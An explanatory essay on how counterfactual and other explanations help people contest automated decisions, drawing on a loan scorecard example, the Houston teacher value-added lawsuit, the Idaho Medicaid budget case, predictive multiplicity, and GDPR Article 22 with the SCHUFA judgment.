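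$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The applicant's real file is *x*, the altered file is *x′*, and *f*(*x′*) is the model's score for the altered file. The target score is *y′*, and *d* is the distance between the two files. The first term penalises an altered file that misses the target, and the second penalises one that is far from the original. In practice, the software solves for *x′* repeatedly, increasing λ until the score is close enough to the target. Starting from different random points can yield different counterfactuals. The applicant can use the result without knowing the model's internal logic.

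For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to all the inputs after dividing each change by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The MAD is the median distance of applicants from the median applicant. Dividing by it makes changes to different inputs comparable, since an extra €1,000 of income is a small change and an extra missed payment is a large one. Adding up absolute changes also favours answers that alter only a few inputs, and those answers are easier to communicate.

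The loan model is simple enough to find the counterfactuals by hand:

| Change to the file | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 57 | Approved |
| Income of €50,000 | 55 | Approved |
| Debt ratio of 0% | 53 | Refused |
| Income of €40,000 and debt ratio of 15% | 55 | Approved |

No possible debt ratio is enough by itself, which neither the list of points nor the table of shares makes obvious.

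The published formula needs two adjustments before it gives these answers. First, its squared term pulls the score towards exactly 55, which penalises the 57 for a clean record, so the bank has to make 55 a minimum instead. Second, the average number of missed payments is 0.25, so at least three quarters of applicants have none. The MAD for that input is therefore zero, and the formula divides by it. Someone at the bank has to decide how large a change one missed payment counts as.

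That decision determines which explanation the applicant gets. If the MAD for income is €8,000, raising her income to €50,000 is a distance of 2.5. If the bank sets the distance for a missed payment at 1, it will tell her that a clean record would have got her the loan. If it sets the distance at 3, it will tell her that an income of €50,000 would have. Both explanations are true, but only the one about her record mentions something she might be able to dispute. Huang and Grote (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a decision-maker can select whichever true counterfactual suits its interests. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions, with a case worker to help choose them. The number is limited because someone could otherwise use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private data from it.

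Wachter and colleagues found that the distance measure affected their own results. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. With an unscaled distance, the software assigned fractional and negative values to race. When they restricted race to its two real values, the software produced impossible earlier grades such as −1.6. Scaling the inputs brought the grades back into a normal range. The counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which was evidence that the model's predictions depended on race. The researchers point out that finding no such counterfactual would not have shown that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual describes only some of the factors in a decision.

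A counterfactual can also be true and still be poor advice. The applicant cannot undo a payment she missed last year, and reaching an income of €50,000 would require a rise of two thirds. Researchers use the term recourse for advice on what a person could do to get a better decision. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) stresses that such advice must account for how inputs affect each other, for instance that savings depend on salary. In the loan model, income affects the debt ratio. The applicant owes €12,000, so if her income rose to €45,000 and her debt stayed the same, her debt ratio would fall to about 27% and her score would be just over 55. The counterfactual of €50,000 is €5,000 more than she needs because it holds the debt ratio fixed.

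People also differ in what they can change. Budde and colleagues built a method that lets people exclude inputs they cannot change before the software searches for a recommendation. Respecting these limits often made the recommendations less plausible or less likely to reverse the decision. Some applicants may have no realistic route to approval, and a bank that sends them a counterfactual anyway makes the refusal look like their own failure to act.

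Readers also tend to extend a counterfactual beyond what it states. The applicant will naturally take "an income of €50,000" to mean €50,000 or more, and for this scorecard she is right. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) says that this reading can be wrong for a complex model, where a slightly different income could lead to another refusal. It proposes accompanying the explanation with a card that gives an interpretation that holds for the model in question.

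### A mistake in the record

Suppose the applicant never missed a payment and the bank has attached another person's record to her file. The list of points and the attribution both show her the missed payment, and so does the counterfactual if the bank chooses the one about that payment. She can then send proof that she paid on time, and the bank can rerun the model and get 57.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) states the condition formally. Assuming the model itself is correct, a person has grounds to contest a decision if she can prove her true data and the model would have decided differently with them. The applicant meets this condition for the missed payment. If the mistake were instead in her debt ratio, and the true figure were 20% rather than 40%, her score would rise only to 49. She could insist that the bank correct the record, but that alone would not get her the loan.

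None of the three methods is an efficient way to find such mistakes. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whom a bank refuses because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert her, since she can work out the true figure, but the bank may send her one about something else. They conclude that it is easier to show people the data on file and ask whether it is correct. But people usually know only the data they entered themselves, and a mistake can just as easily be in what the bank collected elsewhere.

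The applicant also needs enough detail to check the explanation. "Missed payment on record" does not identify the lender or the month, so she may not know which bank statement to look for. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) treats this as a separate way for a challenge to fail, in which someone receives an explanation but can neither verify nor dispute it.

### Whether the weight is justified

Now suppose the record is correct, but the applicant thinks 12 points is too much for one missed payment. The formula gives a missed payment the same weight as €24,000 of annual income or 60 percentage points of debt ratio. She might reasonably doubt that a borrower who once paid late is as risky as one who earns €24,000 less.

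None of the three explanations can show whether the weight is justified. The scorecard shows her the 12, the attribution converts it to −9, and the counterfactual shows its effect on the result, but all of them take the weight as given and can be accurate even if the rule is bad. To defend the weight, the bank would need repayment records from many borrowers, showing how much more often people with one missed payment default. It would also have to defend choices that data cannot settle, such as counting a payment missed during a hospital stay the same as any other.

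Huang and Grote use "justification" for the question of whether an organisation should use a model at all, which they separate from contesting a single decision. Justification concerns everyone the model might affect. Developers and decision-makers have to provide the evidence, because ordinary people cannot be expected to evaluate a model statistically. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the applicant in a weak position if her only complaint is about the weight. She would be asking the bank to change its policy, and the employee who reviews her file may have no authority to do that.

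*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limit, based on interviews with 14 specialists in AI policy and design. The specialists thought that neither explanations nor ways to contest decisions would be effective if the policy behind a system was incompatible with the values of trustworthy AI.

### What different people need to know

Schmude and colleagues read the 2019 guidelines as requiring both local and global explanations. A local explanation concerns one decision, while a global explanation covers the whole system, including the organisation's processes, design choices and reasons for using it. The scorecard's formula gives both the reasons for one refusal and the rule for all of them. With a complex model, the reasons for one decision have to be worked out separately from the model's overall behaviour. The bank might find that income has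 the largest average effect across all its applicants, but this would mislead someone whose missed payment counted against her more than four times as much as her income did.

A lay applicant needs the local explanation, which covers the data the bank used, the reasons that counted most, and whether correcting the data would change the result. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice has similarly said that people are entitled to the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form they can understand. This does not mean the algorithm itself or a formula they cannot use. Many applicants could use a formula with three inputs, but one with 941 weights, the number in Wachter and colleagues' small network, would not help anyone.

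The bank employee who reviews the refusal needs the same reasons, and a way to correct the file and run the model again. The employee also needs to know what the model leaves out. For example, if the applicant was in hospital when the payment was due, an employee who doesn't know that the model excludes this information may assume that the score already reflects it.

A regulator needs global information: the model's weights, the repayment data behind them, and the results for different groups of applicants. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do. Counterfactuals can still help if the regulator runs many of them. Huang and Grote give the example of a hiring model that rejects a non-white woman. It would still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but would accept her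 if she were a white man. Testing race and sex separately would miss this discrimination. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of forbidden characteristics, so testing them all is too much work for a rejected candidate but feasible for an authority with access to the model.

### What people understand and can use

User studies from 2025 and 2026 give only limited support to the common view that counterfactuals are easy to understand. People hold this view partly because children learn to reason about what might have been.

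*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing people in the position of a decision subject. Laypeople read scenarios, including one about a 67-year-old retiree whom a bank refuses a loan to renovate her home, and rated six kinds of explanation. One listed all the causes and one was a counterfactual. The others compared the person with somebody who got the opposite result, with their own earlier situation, or with similar cases. Explanations built on a contrast, including counterfactuals, were not in general the most preferred or the easiest to understand, and ratings varied with the person and the situation. However, the participants were imagining a refusal, and someone who needed the money might read the explanation more carefully.

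Other studies asked people to make decisions with the help of a system, so they are weaker evidence about the people affected by such decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants who assessed loan applications understood counterfactuals significantly less well than feature-based explanations, which show how much each input contributed. Twelve participants described rule-based explanations as useful and easy to understand, while eight called feature-based ones helpful and six called counterfactuals helpful. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) reports a similar order for a system that monitors business processes. Rules got the highest satisfaction ratings, averaging 3.80 and 3.61 in the two groups, and counterfactuals got the lowest, at 3.41 and 3.19. These results favour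 simple models, whose rules a deployer can state without any post-hoc method.

The wording of a counterfactual may matter as well. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI system that gave no explanation, importance scores for the inputs, a counterfactual with a single value, or a counterfactual with a range of values. Only the people who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than those with no explanation. They also let the system decide more often, although this effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house. None of the explanations made people better at predicting what the system would do with a new house.

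Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are superior, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests, because they found no significant difference between the kinds of explanation themselves. Still, a range would suit the loan example, since "at least €50,000" adds only two words to "€50,000" and removes any doubt about what happens above that figure.

Text also seems to help laypeople more than experts. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), participants rated charts of SHAP values shown alone, with generic text, and with text adapted to the context. Laypeople found the charts clearer with generic text and clearer still with adapted text, while experts saw little difference between the two texts and preferred brevity. A bank that tests its letters on its own data scientists will therefore learn little about how customers read them.

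Banks could easily add statements that begin with "even if". *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) presents a study in which people compared two pieces of feedback that a bank official might give a loan customer and judged the more elaborate "even if" explanations more useful. The bank could tell the refused applicant that it would have turned her down even if she had had no debts. This could stop her from spending her savings on paying them off before she applies again.

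Researchers could test whether people can contest a decision by giving them refusals based on files with a planted error and counting how many find the error and ask for the right correction. This would be a better test than ratings of clarity and usefulness, which do not establish that ability. The loan applicant's letter would be most likely to pass if it listed the three facts the bank used, the lender and month of the missed payment, her score of 45, the 55 she needed, and the 57 she would have scored without the missed payment.

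## Why a decision that cannot be explained is hard to contest or correct

### From notice to correction

Correcting a wrong automated decision requires four steps. The decision subject must learn that a decision was made and how, find a ground for objecting, and put the objection to someone with the authority to change the outcome. That person must then test the objection and, if it holds, change the decision. Without reasons for the decision, the decision subject and the reviewer face different difficulties.

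A woman whose insurer refuses her medicine claim without giving a reason does not know what to contest. The insurer may think that her policy excludes the drug, that her receipt is forged or that her premium is overdue, and she would need different evidence to answer each. If she answers all three, she spends time on undisputed points and may still miss the real one. Her complaint may also reach an employee who can read the file but not change it. If the insurer then rejects her objection without giving reasons, she cannot tell whether anyone considered it, and she has no reasoning to challenge on appeal.

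The reviewer has the file but does not know which facts in it led to the refusal. The customer's objection is likely to be vague, because she had to guess the reason for the refusal. If the reviewer finds a mistake, such as a wrong date of purchase, he cannot tell whether it affected the decision unless he can correct it and run the software again. If he cannot do that, he has to let the refusal stand or decide the claim himself. Even if he reverses the refusal, he cannot report what the software did wrong, so the next customer may get the same refusal.

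An unexplained flag is harder to review than a refusal, because someone reviewing a refusal can at least look up the policy. If a benefits official sees only that software has marked a file as possible fraud, he has no specific allegation to test. He can search the file for irregularities, and in a thick file he will probably find one, but it may have nothing to do with why the software flagged the file.

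Schmude and colleagues described one such case, the fraud-detection algorithm of the French family benefits agency, to their 14 specialists. They asked the specialists to consider it from the position of the agency and from that of a fictional recipient whom the algorithm had flagged. One specialist doubted that people could properly use a right to contest without help. Another expected that an agency that did everything properly would be overwhelmed with requests. Explaining decisions might reduce the number of requests, since people who find the reasons acceptable have less cause to object.

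### Teachers who could not check their scores

Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal can bring a representative to a hearing, cross-examine witnesses and present evidence. Teachers in Houston had these rights but had no way to check the scores that put their jobs at risk.

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, a statistical estimate of how much a teacher improves pupils' test results. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the software company SAS calculated the score by comparing the average growth in the test scores of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. SAS then converted the score into an index based on the ratio of the score to its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers whose index was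 below −2 got the lowest of five ratings. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and did not disclose them to the teachers or the district. The district did not verify or audit the scores, and it conceded that no teacher could reproduce her own score. The teachers' expert witness could not reproduce the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

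The district explained in an FAQ that it could not correct one teacher's score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district. It would have to pay SAS again, and every other teacher's result might change. The judge concluded that a teacher would need the data behind all the scores to be sure of her own.

The union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). They argued that the district had denied them due process, the American constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's property, which can include a job or a benefit. The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed for drug use based on urine tests. The samples no longer existed when the controllers wanted independent tests. The controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but an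 appeals court held that they were entitled to test the result themselves. The Houston teachers also had a general description of the method, and a list of the pupils whose results counted towards their scores. General information about the method was not enough in either case, because the dispute was about a specific result.

The district replied that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer might or might not consider. The judge did not believe that an officer could freely disregard the score the district used to define ineffective teachers. A human reviewer with the formal power to overrule a score may therefore have no practical way to do so if he cannot check it and his employer has set a target for dismissals.

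In May 2017, before any trial, the judge let the due process claim go forward. This was not a final finding that the district had broken the law. He did not think SAS should have to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets intact.

The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores as long as teachers cannot independently test or challenge those scores, according to a union press release that Ravitch (2017) reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*. The American Federation of Teachers expected this to end such dismissals, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. That term of the settlement limits how the district may use a score but does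 not establish whether any teacher's score was right.

### A budget cut in Idaho

In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities received the arithmetic behind their benefits but still could not tell why the benefits had fallen. They lived at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, paid for their care up to an annual budget.

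The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state set these budgets for about 3,600 people. An assessor visited each person and ticked boxes on a form to record, for example, whether the person needed supervision, assistance or total support in using the toilet. Software then converted the answers into a dollar amount. For 2011 to 2012, one woman's budget started at a standard $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments for her other needs.

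The budget notice included copies of the form and the calculation, much like the list of points for the refused loan. These would explain a budget to someone seeing one for the first time, but the people who received the notice already had a budget and wanted to know what had changed. Either their recorded needs or the dollar values in the software might have changed, and they would have to argue differently in each case. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the notice was inadequate because it did not specify why the budgets had decreased. The Medicaid Act requires a notice to give the reasons for the action, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

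The department at first refused to disclose its formula and called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the participants. Once the litigation opened the tool to inspection, the plaintiffs found serious faults. The department had built the tool on 733 of the 3,512 records it started with, after discarding those with plain errors, unmatched identity numbers, missing data or impossible values, such as one person's budget of $24 million. The department's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. They knew they should recalculate it every year but had not done so, and they had never checked how many budgets were actually insufficient.

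This evidence was about the tool as a whole rather than any one person's budget, but it persuaded the judge that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits.

The procedure for appeals had faults of its own:

- A program manager could raise a budget only if a person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase, so she used her own judgment, and people whose appeals she rejected did not learn why.
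- Assessors scored each person's abilities in a booklet and transferred the points by hand from 13 pages to a worksheet. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at particular questions and answers but not copy them, and the department kept the booklet out of hearings, citing the publisher's copyright.
- Officers who heard appeals against a care plan could send the case back to the official who had decided it. They had no power to change a budget or approve a service.
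- In 2015, 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. One of the department's service coordinators testified that most of her clients could not even read the notice.

Better explanations of the software would have done little to fix most of these faults. People who appealed needed the program manager's reasons as much as an explanation of the tool. They also needed a reviewer with the power to act and someone to help them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho ordered the department to write a standard for "health and safety", to give reasons when it rejects an appeal, and to find a competent helper for every participant. It also told the department to plan for regular tests of the tool and for using the relevant parts of the booklet at hearings.

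The settlement that followed in 2016 included clearer budget notices and the right to copy one's assessment, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. But winning access to reasons did not quickly produce better decisions. The ACLU of Idaho complains in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state has yet to put a fair new system in place, and notes that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

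### Four kinds of error

The expert group's guidelines claim that nobody can duly contest a decision without the information that explicability provides. How far this is true depends on what went wrong. The refused medicine claim could be a mistake in at least four ways:

| Error | At the insurer | What the customer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong input | The software misread the name of the drug | The data it used |
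| An unjustified rule | The insurer refuses the drug to everyone over 60, for no medical reason | The rule and the evidence for it |
| A sound rule that does not fit the case | The insurer pays only for a cheaper version, to which she is allergic | Which facts the software took into account |
| A conclusion that is false in fact | The software concluded that she forged the receipt | What the insurer concluded about her |

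When an input is wrong, the customer needs the data more than the reasons, since she can recognise the wrong drug without knowing anything about the model. Wrong inputs are harder to recognise when they come from other people. A Houston teacher could have confirmed every fact about her own pupils and still had a wrong score because of a mistake in another school's data. In Idaho, the crucial inputs were an assessor's judgments about what a person could do, so people needed the scoring sheets to dispute them.

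An unjustified rule takes the most information to challenge. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whose applications for low-skill service jobs failed because of personality tests. If Behm learns that a better test result would have got him an interview, he still has to show that his illness lowered the result and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from earlier jobs helped Behm show this, but another applicant with the same result and the same explanation might have no such evidence. If Behm had instead learned that he would have got the interview had he been of a different race, that alone could be enough to challenge the decision.

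The specialists whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed made a related distinction between descriptive explanations, which cover how a system works, and normative ones, which cover why its rules and use are legitimate. A person who objects to a rule needs the normative kind. The Houston judge, in a footnote, separated the question of whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from the question of whether the score measured good teaching. The teachers' claim that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching failed because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and it would have failed even if SAS had published all its code.

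Few individuals can challenge a rule by themselves. The specialists considered collective action, such as class actions, more effective against a pattern of decisions than individual complaints. The Idaho case was a class action, and the court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 for four years of work, including the investigation of the budget tool. No single participant would have spent that much to dispute a budget that started at around $24,000.

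A sound rule that misfits the case is easier to dispute if the person knows what makes their case unusual. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's software predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and it would not have done so if he were not a vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the rule is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron. From the counterfactual, he can see which pattern the software applied and explain why it doesn't hold for him. Huang and Grote point out that he needs considerable medical knowledge to do this. A list of the software's inputs might also help, because he or his doctor would notice that his blood disorder was missing from it.

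To contest a factually false conclusion, a customer may not need to know anything about the software. A woman accused of forging a receipt can ask the pharmacist to confirm the sale. But she must know what she is accused of, because she would not think to call the pharmacist if she believed the problem was an overdue premium.

### What an explanation can prove

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) sets a stricter test. It asks what evidence would oblige a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own standards. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot observe this in advance, so it accepts some risk and lends to anyone whose probability of repayment is above a threshold τ. The correct decision on the available facts is then

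$$d(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(x)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *x* is the applicant's true data, *p*(*x*) is the true probability that someone with those data repays, and 1 means approval. The bank has neither of these. It uses a model's estimate of the probability and the data in its records, and either can be wrong. Even a correct probability leaves room for error, since some people with poor prospects would have repaid.

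The researchers derive four levels of contestability from this, listed here from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank misjudged the fact itself: she would have repaid | Facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true data warrant a different decision | Wrong data on file, disagreement among equally good models |
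| "Somewhere" contestability | The model decides some similar case wrongly | Counterfactuals, anchors |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some similar case | LIME |

LIME is a form of feature attribution that fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for files close to the applicant's. An anchor is a set of conditions, such as a loan of more than 31 months and a low account balance, that almost guarantees the same decision for similar files.

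The researchers argue that such explanations reach only the two lowest levels, even with the help of sound common sense. They trained a decision tree on a German credit dataset without limiting its growth, so it fitted the data too closely. It refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. Common sense suggests that two nearly identical requests should get the same answer, and that borrowing more should not make approval more likely. So the model has presumably made a mistake on one of the requests. But the mistake may be the approval of the larger loan, so the applicant has not shown that the model was wrong to refuse her.

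Common sense can also be wrong. A bank may lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Here the explanation conflicts with intuition even though the model has made no mistake.

This argument is convincing about what explanations prove by themselves, but explanations are still more useful than the paper's title suggests. A person rarely has to prove her whole case at the start. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence enough to trigger a review from evidence enough to overturn the decision, and they require only the first for a decision to count as contestable. The approval at 1,382 would surely justify a second look. An explanation can also lead someone to better evidence, as when the refused loan applicant sees a missed payment that was not hers and sends proof. The researchers take the bank's aims and threshold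 as given and set aside ethical objections, so their result does not cover someone who discovers that the model counted her race against her.

### When equally good models disagree

The most unusual evidence the paper proposes is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models that are about equally accurate overall give different answers about the same person. This can happen because training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process.

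Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, and 70 of them refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general,

$$P(\hat d\neq d)\;\ge\;\min\{P(\hat d=1),\,P(\hat d=0)\}$$

where $\hat d$ is the decision of a randomly chosen model. The formula assumes that the data on file are correct.

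The researchers list this among the kinds of evidence that can warrant a reversal, which seems too strong for most cases. The 30% describes the bank's method of choosing a model, not the probability that this refusal was wrong. If refusal is correct, all 70 models that refused her are right. The smaller share of models can never exceed 50%, so it cannot show that an error is more likely than not. If 70 models approve an applicant and 30 refuse her, the approval is just as doubtful, but she will not complain. A split does show that the outcome depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a person to examine the case. If the models divide evenly, the bank can hardly claim that its model supports a refusal.

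Models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, so their agreement does not show that a decision is correct. If all 100 models refuse an applicant, the formula gives its minimum value of zero even if the refusal is wrong.

Splits are likely when the estimates lie close to the threshold or are widely spread around it. Similarly, in Houston, a teacher with an index of −2.01 and one with −1.99 got different ratings because they fell on either side of a category boundary, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them. A teacher who knew this could have asked for a review even without an explanation of how SAS had calculated her score.

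Applicants cannot produce such evidence themselves, since only the bank can train the models. The researchers want the bank to report how much the models disagree in each person's case, using models drawn at random without looking at that person's data. They acknowledge that this could be expensive, because every model in the set would have to meet the same standards of fairness and accountability as the one in use.

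### Deciding again without the model

Reviewers can sometimes do without an explanation by making the decision again. In the paper's example, a student accused of cheating on an essay can show her professor her earlier drafts, handwritten notes and the file's version history. The professor can judge from these whether she wrote the essay, even if nobody can say why the detection software flagged it. The researchers use the term "overruling evidence" for facts like these, which the system did not consider and which would change the decision.

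They also prove that taking more evidence into account does not increase the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof assumes the best possible prediction from the evidence in each case, and a tired official with a long file may predict much less accurately. The result still supports letting people submit facts that the system ignored, especially if the system is not very accurate.

The guidelines' claim is therefore too strong if it means that people always need an explanation of the model's output. The student can contest the accusation without one, but she needs to know that somebody has accused her, of what, and what her professor will accept as proof. A specialist told Schmude and colleagues that in the expert group "we put as principle something that wasn't really possible 100%", partly because of its connection with contesting decisions.

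Idaho provides some evidence that fresh decisions can correct a system's mistakes. The department let staff reconsider the software's budgets until it abolished the practice. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 62% of the reconsidered budgets rose. This is not the tool's error rate, since the people who sought reconsideration probably had the most to complain about, and a larger budget is not necessarily more accurate. But a reviewer can consult medical records and talk to the family to learn how much care someone needs, regardless of how the formula set the budget.

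A reviewer who decides a case afresh needs evidence that does not come from the system. The Houston teachers alleged that supervisors were required to match their ratings of classroom teaching to the value-added scores. The district denied it, and the judge found the facts in dispute. If the allegation was true, a reviewer who set the score aside and used the classroom ratings would still have been relying on the score indirectly.

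This approach also works better for facts than for predictions. The professor can find out whether the student wrote her essay, but a loan officer cannot find out today whether an applicant will repay in five years. He can only make his own prediction. If he combines it with the model's score without knowing what the model took into account, he may count the same missed payment twice. He can avoid this by ignoring the score, but then he loses whatever the model had learned from thousands of other borrowers.

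Even a good new decision helps only the person who asked for it. If the insurer's rule about patients over 60 has no medical basis, a sympathetic reviewer can approve the claims of those who complain, but the software will keep applying the rule to everyone else.

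## What the law requires of automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, began to apply in May 2018, almost a year before the expert group published its final guidelines. It prohibits many automated decisions. For those it permits, people have a right to human intervention, so a customer can have a person re-examine an automated refusal. Organisations must also tell people about the logic involved. Lawyers argued for years over whether this information had to include the reasons for a particular decision, until the EU's highest court settled most of the dispute in 2025.

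These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's data. The controller is usually the deployer, but it can also be a company that calculates scores and sells them to others.

### A prohibition with exceptions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The refusal of the woman's medicine claim would probably qualify, however cheap the drug was, because it concerns her rights under her policy. Every decision that meets Article 22's single threshold carries the same minimum rights, whereas the guidelines scale the explanation to the severity of an error.

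The word "right" suggests that people have to claim it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that reading in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
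- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must let people obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, which the CJEU held must include at least the same three rights. Article 22 does not specify how quickly a reviewer must act, what the reviewer must look at, or whether the person gets reasons if the decision stands.

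A stricter rule applies to sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion. A controller may base an automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in either case. A receipt for a prescribed drug reveals something about the patient's health, so the woman's insurer cannot justify its automated refusals merely by arguing that it needs automation to run the policy.

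Article 22 covers only decisions that are *solely* automated. If a caseworker reads the file and weighs the software's recommendation against it, neither the article nor the three rights apply. An organisation could try to exploit this by having an employee approve every result unread. In their 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities took the position that this token gesture does not count as human involvement. But an outsider can rarely see how carefully an employee read a file, so a person who is refused may be unable to tell whether Article 22 applies.

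### The dispute over a right to explanation

Three articles of the GDPR require a controller to inform people about automated decisions. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. All three require, in the same words, that the controller disclose that it uses automated decision-making and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the person.

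In the GDPR, the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71, which lists safeguards that should accompany automated decisions. The list also includes human intervention and the right to challenge the decision. Article 22, which is binding, unlike a recital, includes human intervention and the right to challenge the decision but omits the right to an explanation.

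In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded from this that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. They saw the omission from Article 22 as deliberate, since legislators had considered including the explanation and moved it to the recital. They also made an argument from timing. A controller has to provide the information under Articles 13 and 14 when it obtains the data, before it has made any decision, so the information can only be about how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so they thought it should mean the same. (Floridi led the committee that proposed explicability as an ethical principle a year later, so he evidently did not think that the law already covered it.)

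Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that "meaningful" must be interpreted according to what people need the information for. Someone who wants to contest a refusal of credit cannot do much with a general description of credit scoring. On this view, the label "right to explanation" matters little, because information must help people use their rights to be meaningful.

The timing argument is good for Articles 13 and 14 but weaker for Article 15, because people can make a request under Article 15 after receiving a decision, when the controller has specific reasons to give. The omission from Article 22 was harder to answer. The CJEU did not decide the question until 2025, and it first had to decide which company must provide the information when one calculates a score and another acts on it.

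### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates scores predicting, for example, whether a consumer will repay a loan. It places the consumer in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman identified in court papers as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong.

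SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to say which elements it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

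The Wiesbaden judges saw that SCHUFA's argument would leave OQ with nobody who could be required to explain the score and was able to do so. If only the lender makes a decision, SCHUFA doesn't have to explain its score. The lender does, but it cannot because it does not know how SCHUFA calculated it. The Houston teachers were in a similar position. Only the school district could dismiss them, but it did not know how the company had calculated their scores. The judges referred the matter to the CJEU in Luxembourg, which interpreted Article 22 for the first time, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes.

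The GDPR does not define "decision", but the CJEU found the term broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness, because it covers acts that significantly affect a person in many different ways. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. As for its effect, the Wiesbaden court had established that banks almost always refuse a loan if the score is too low. The CJEU added that a narrower reading would let companies get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them. It therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

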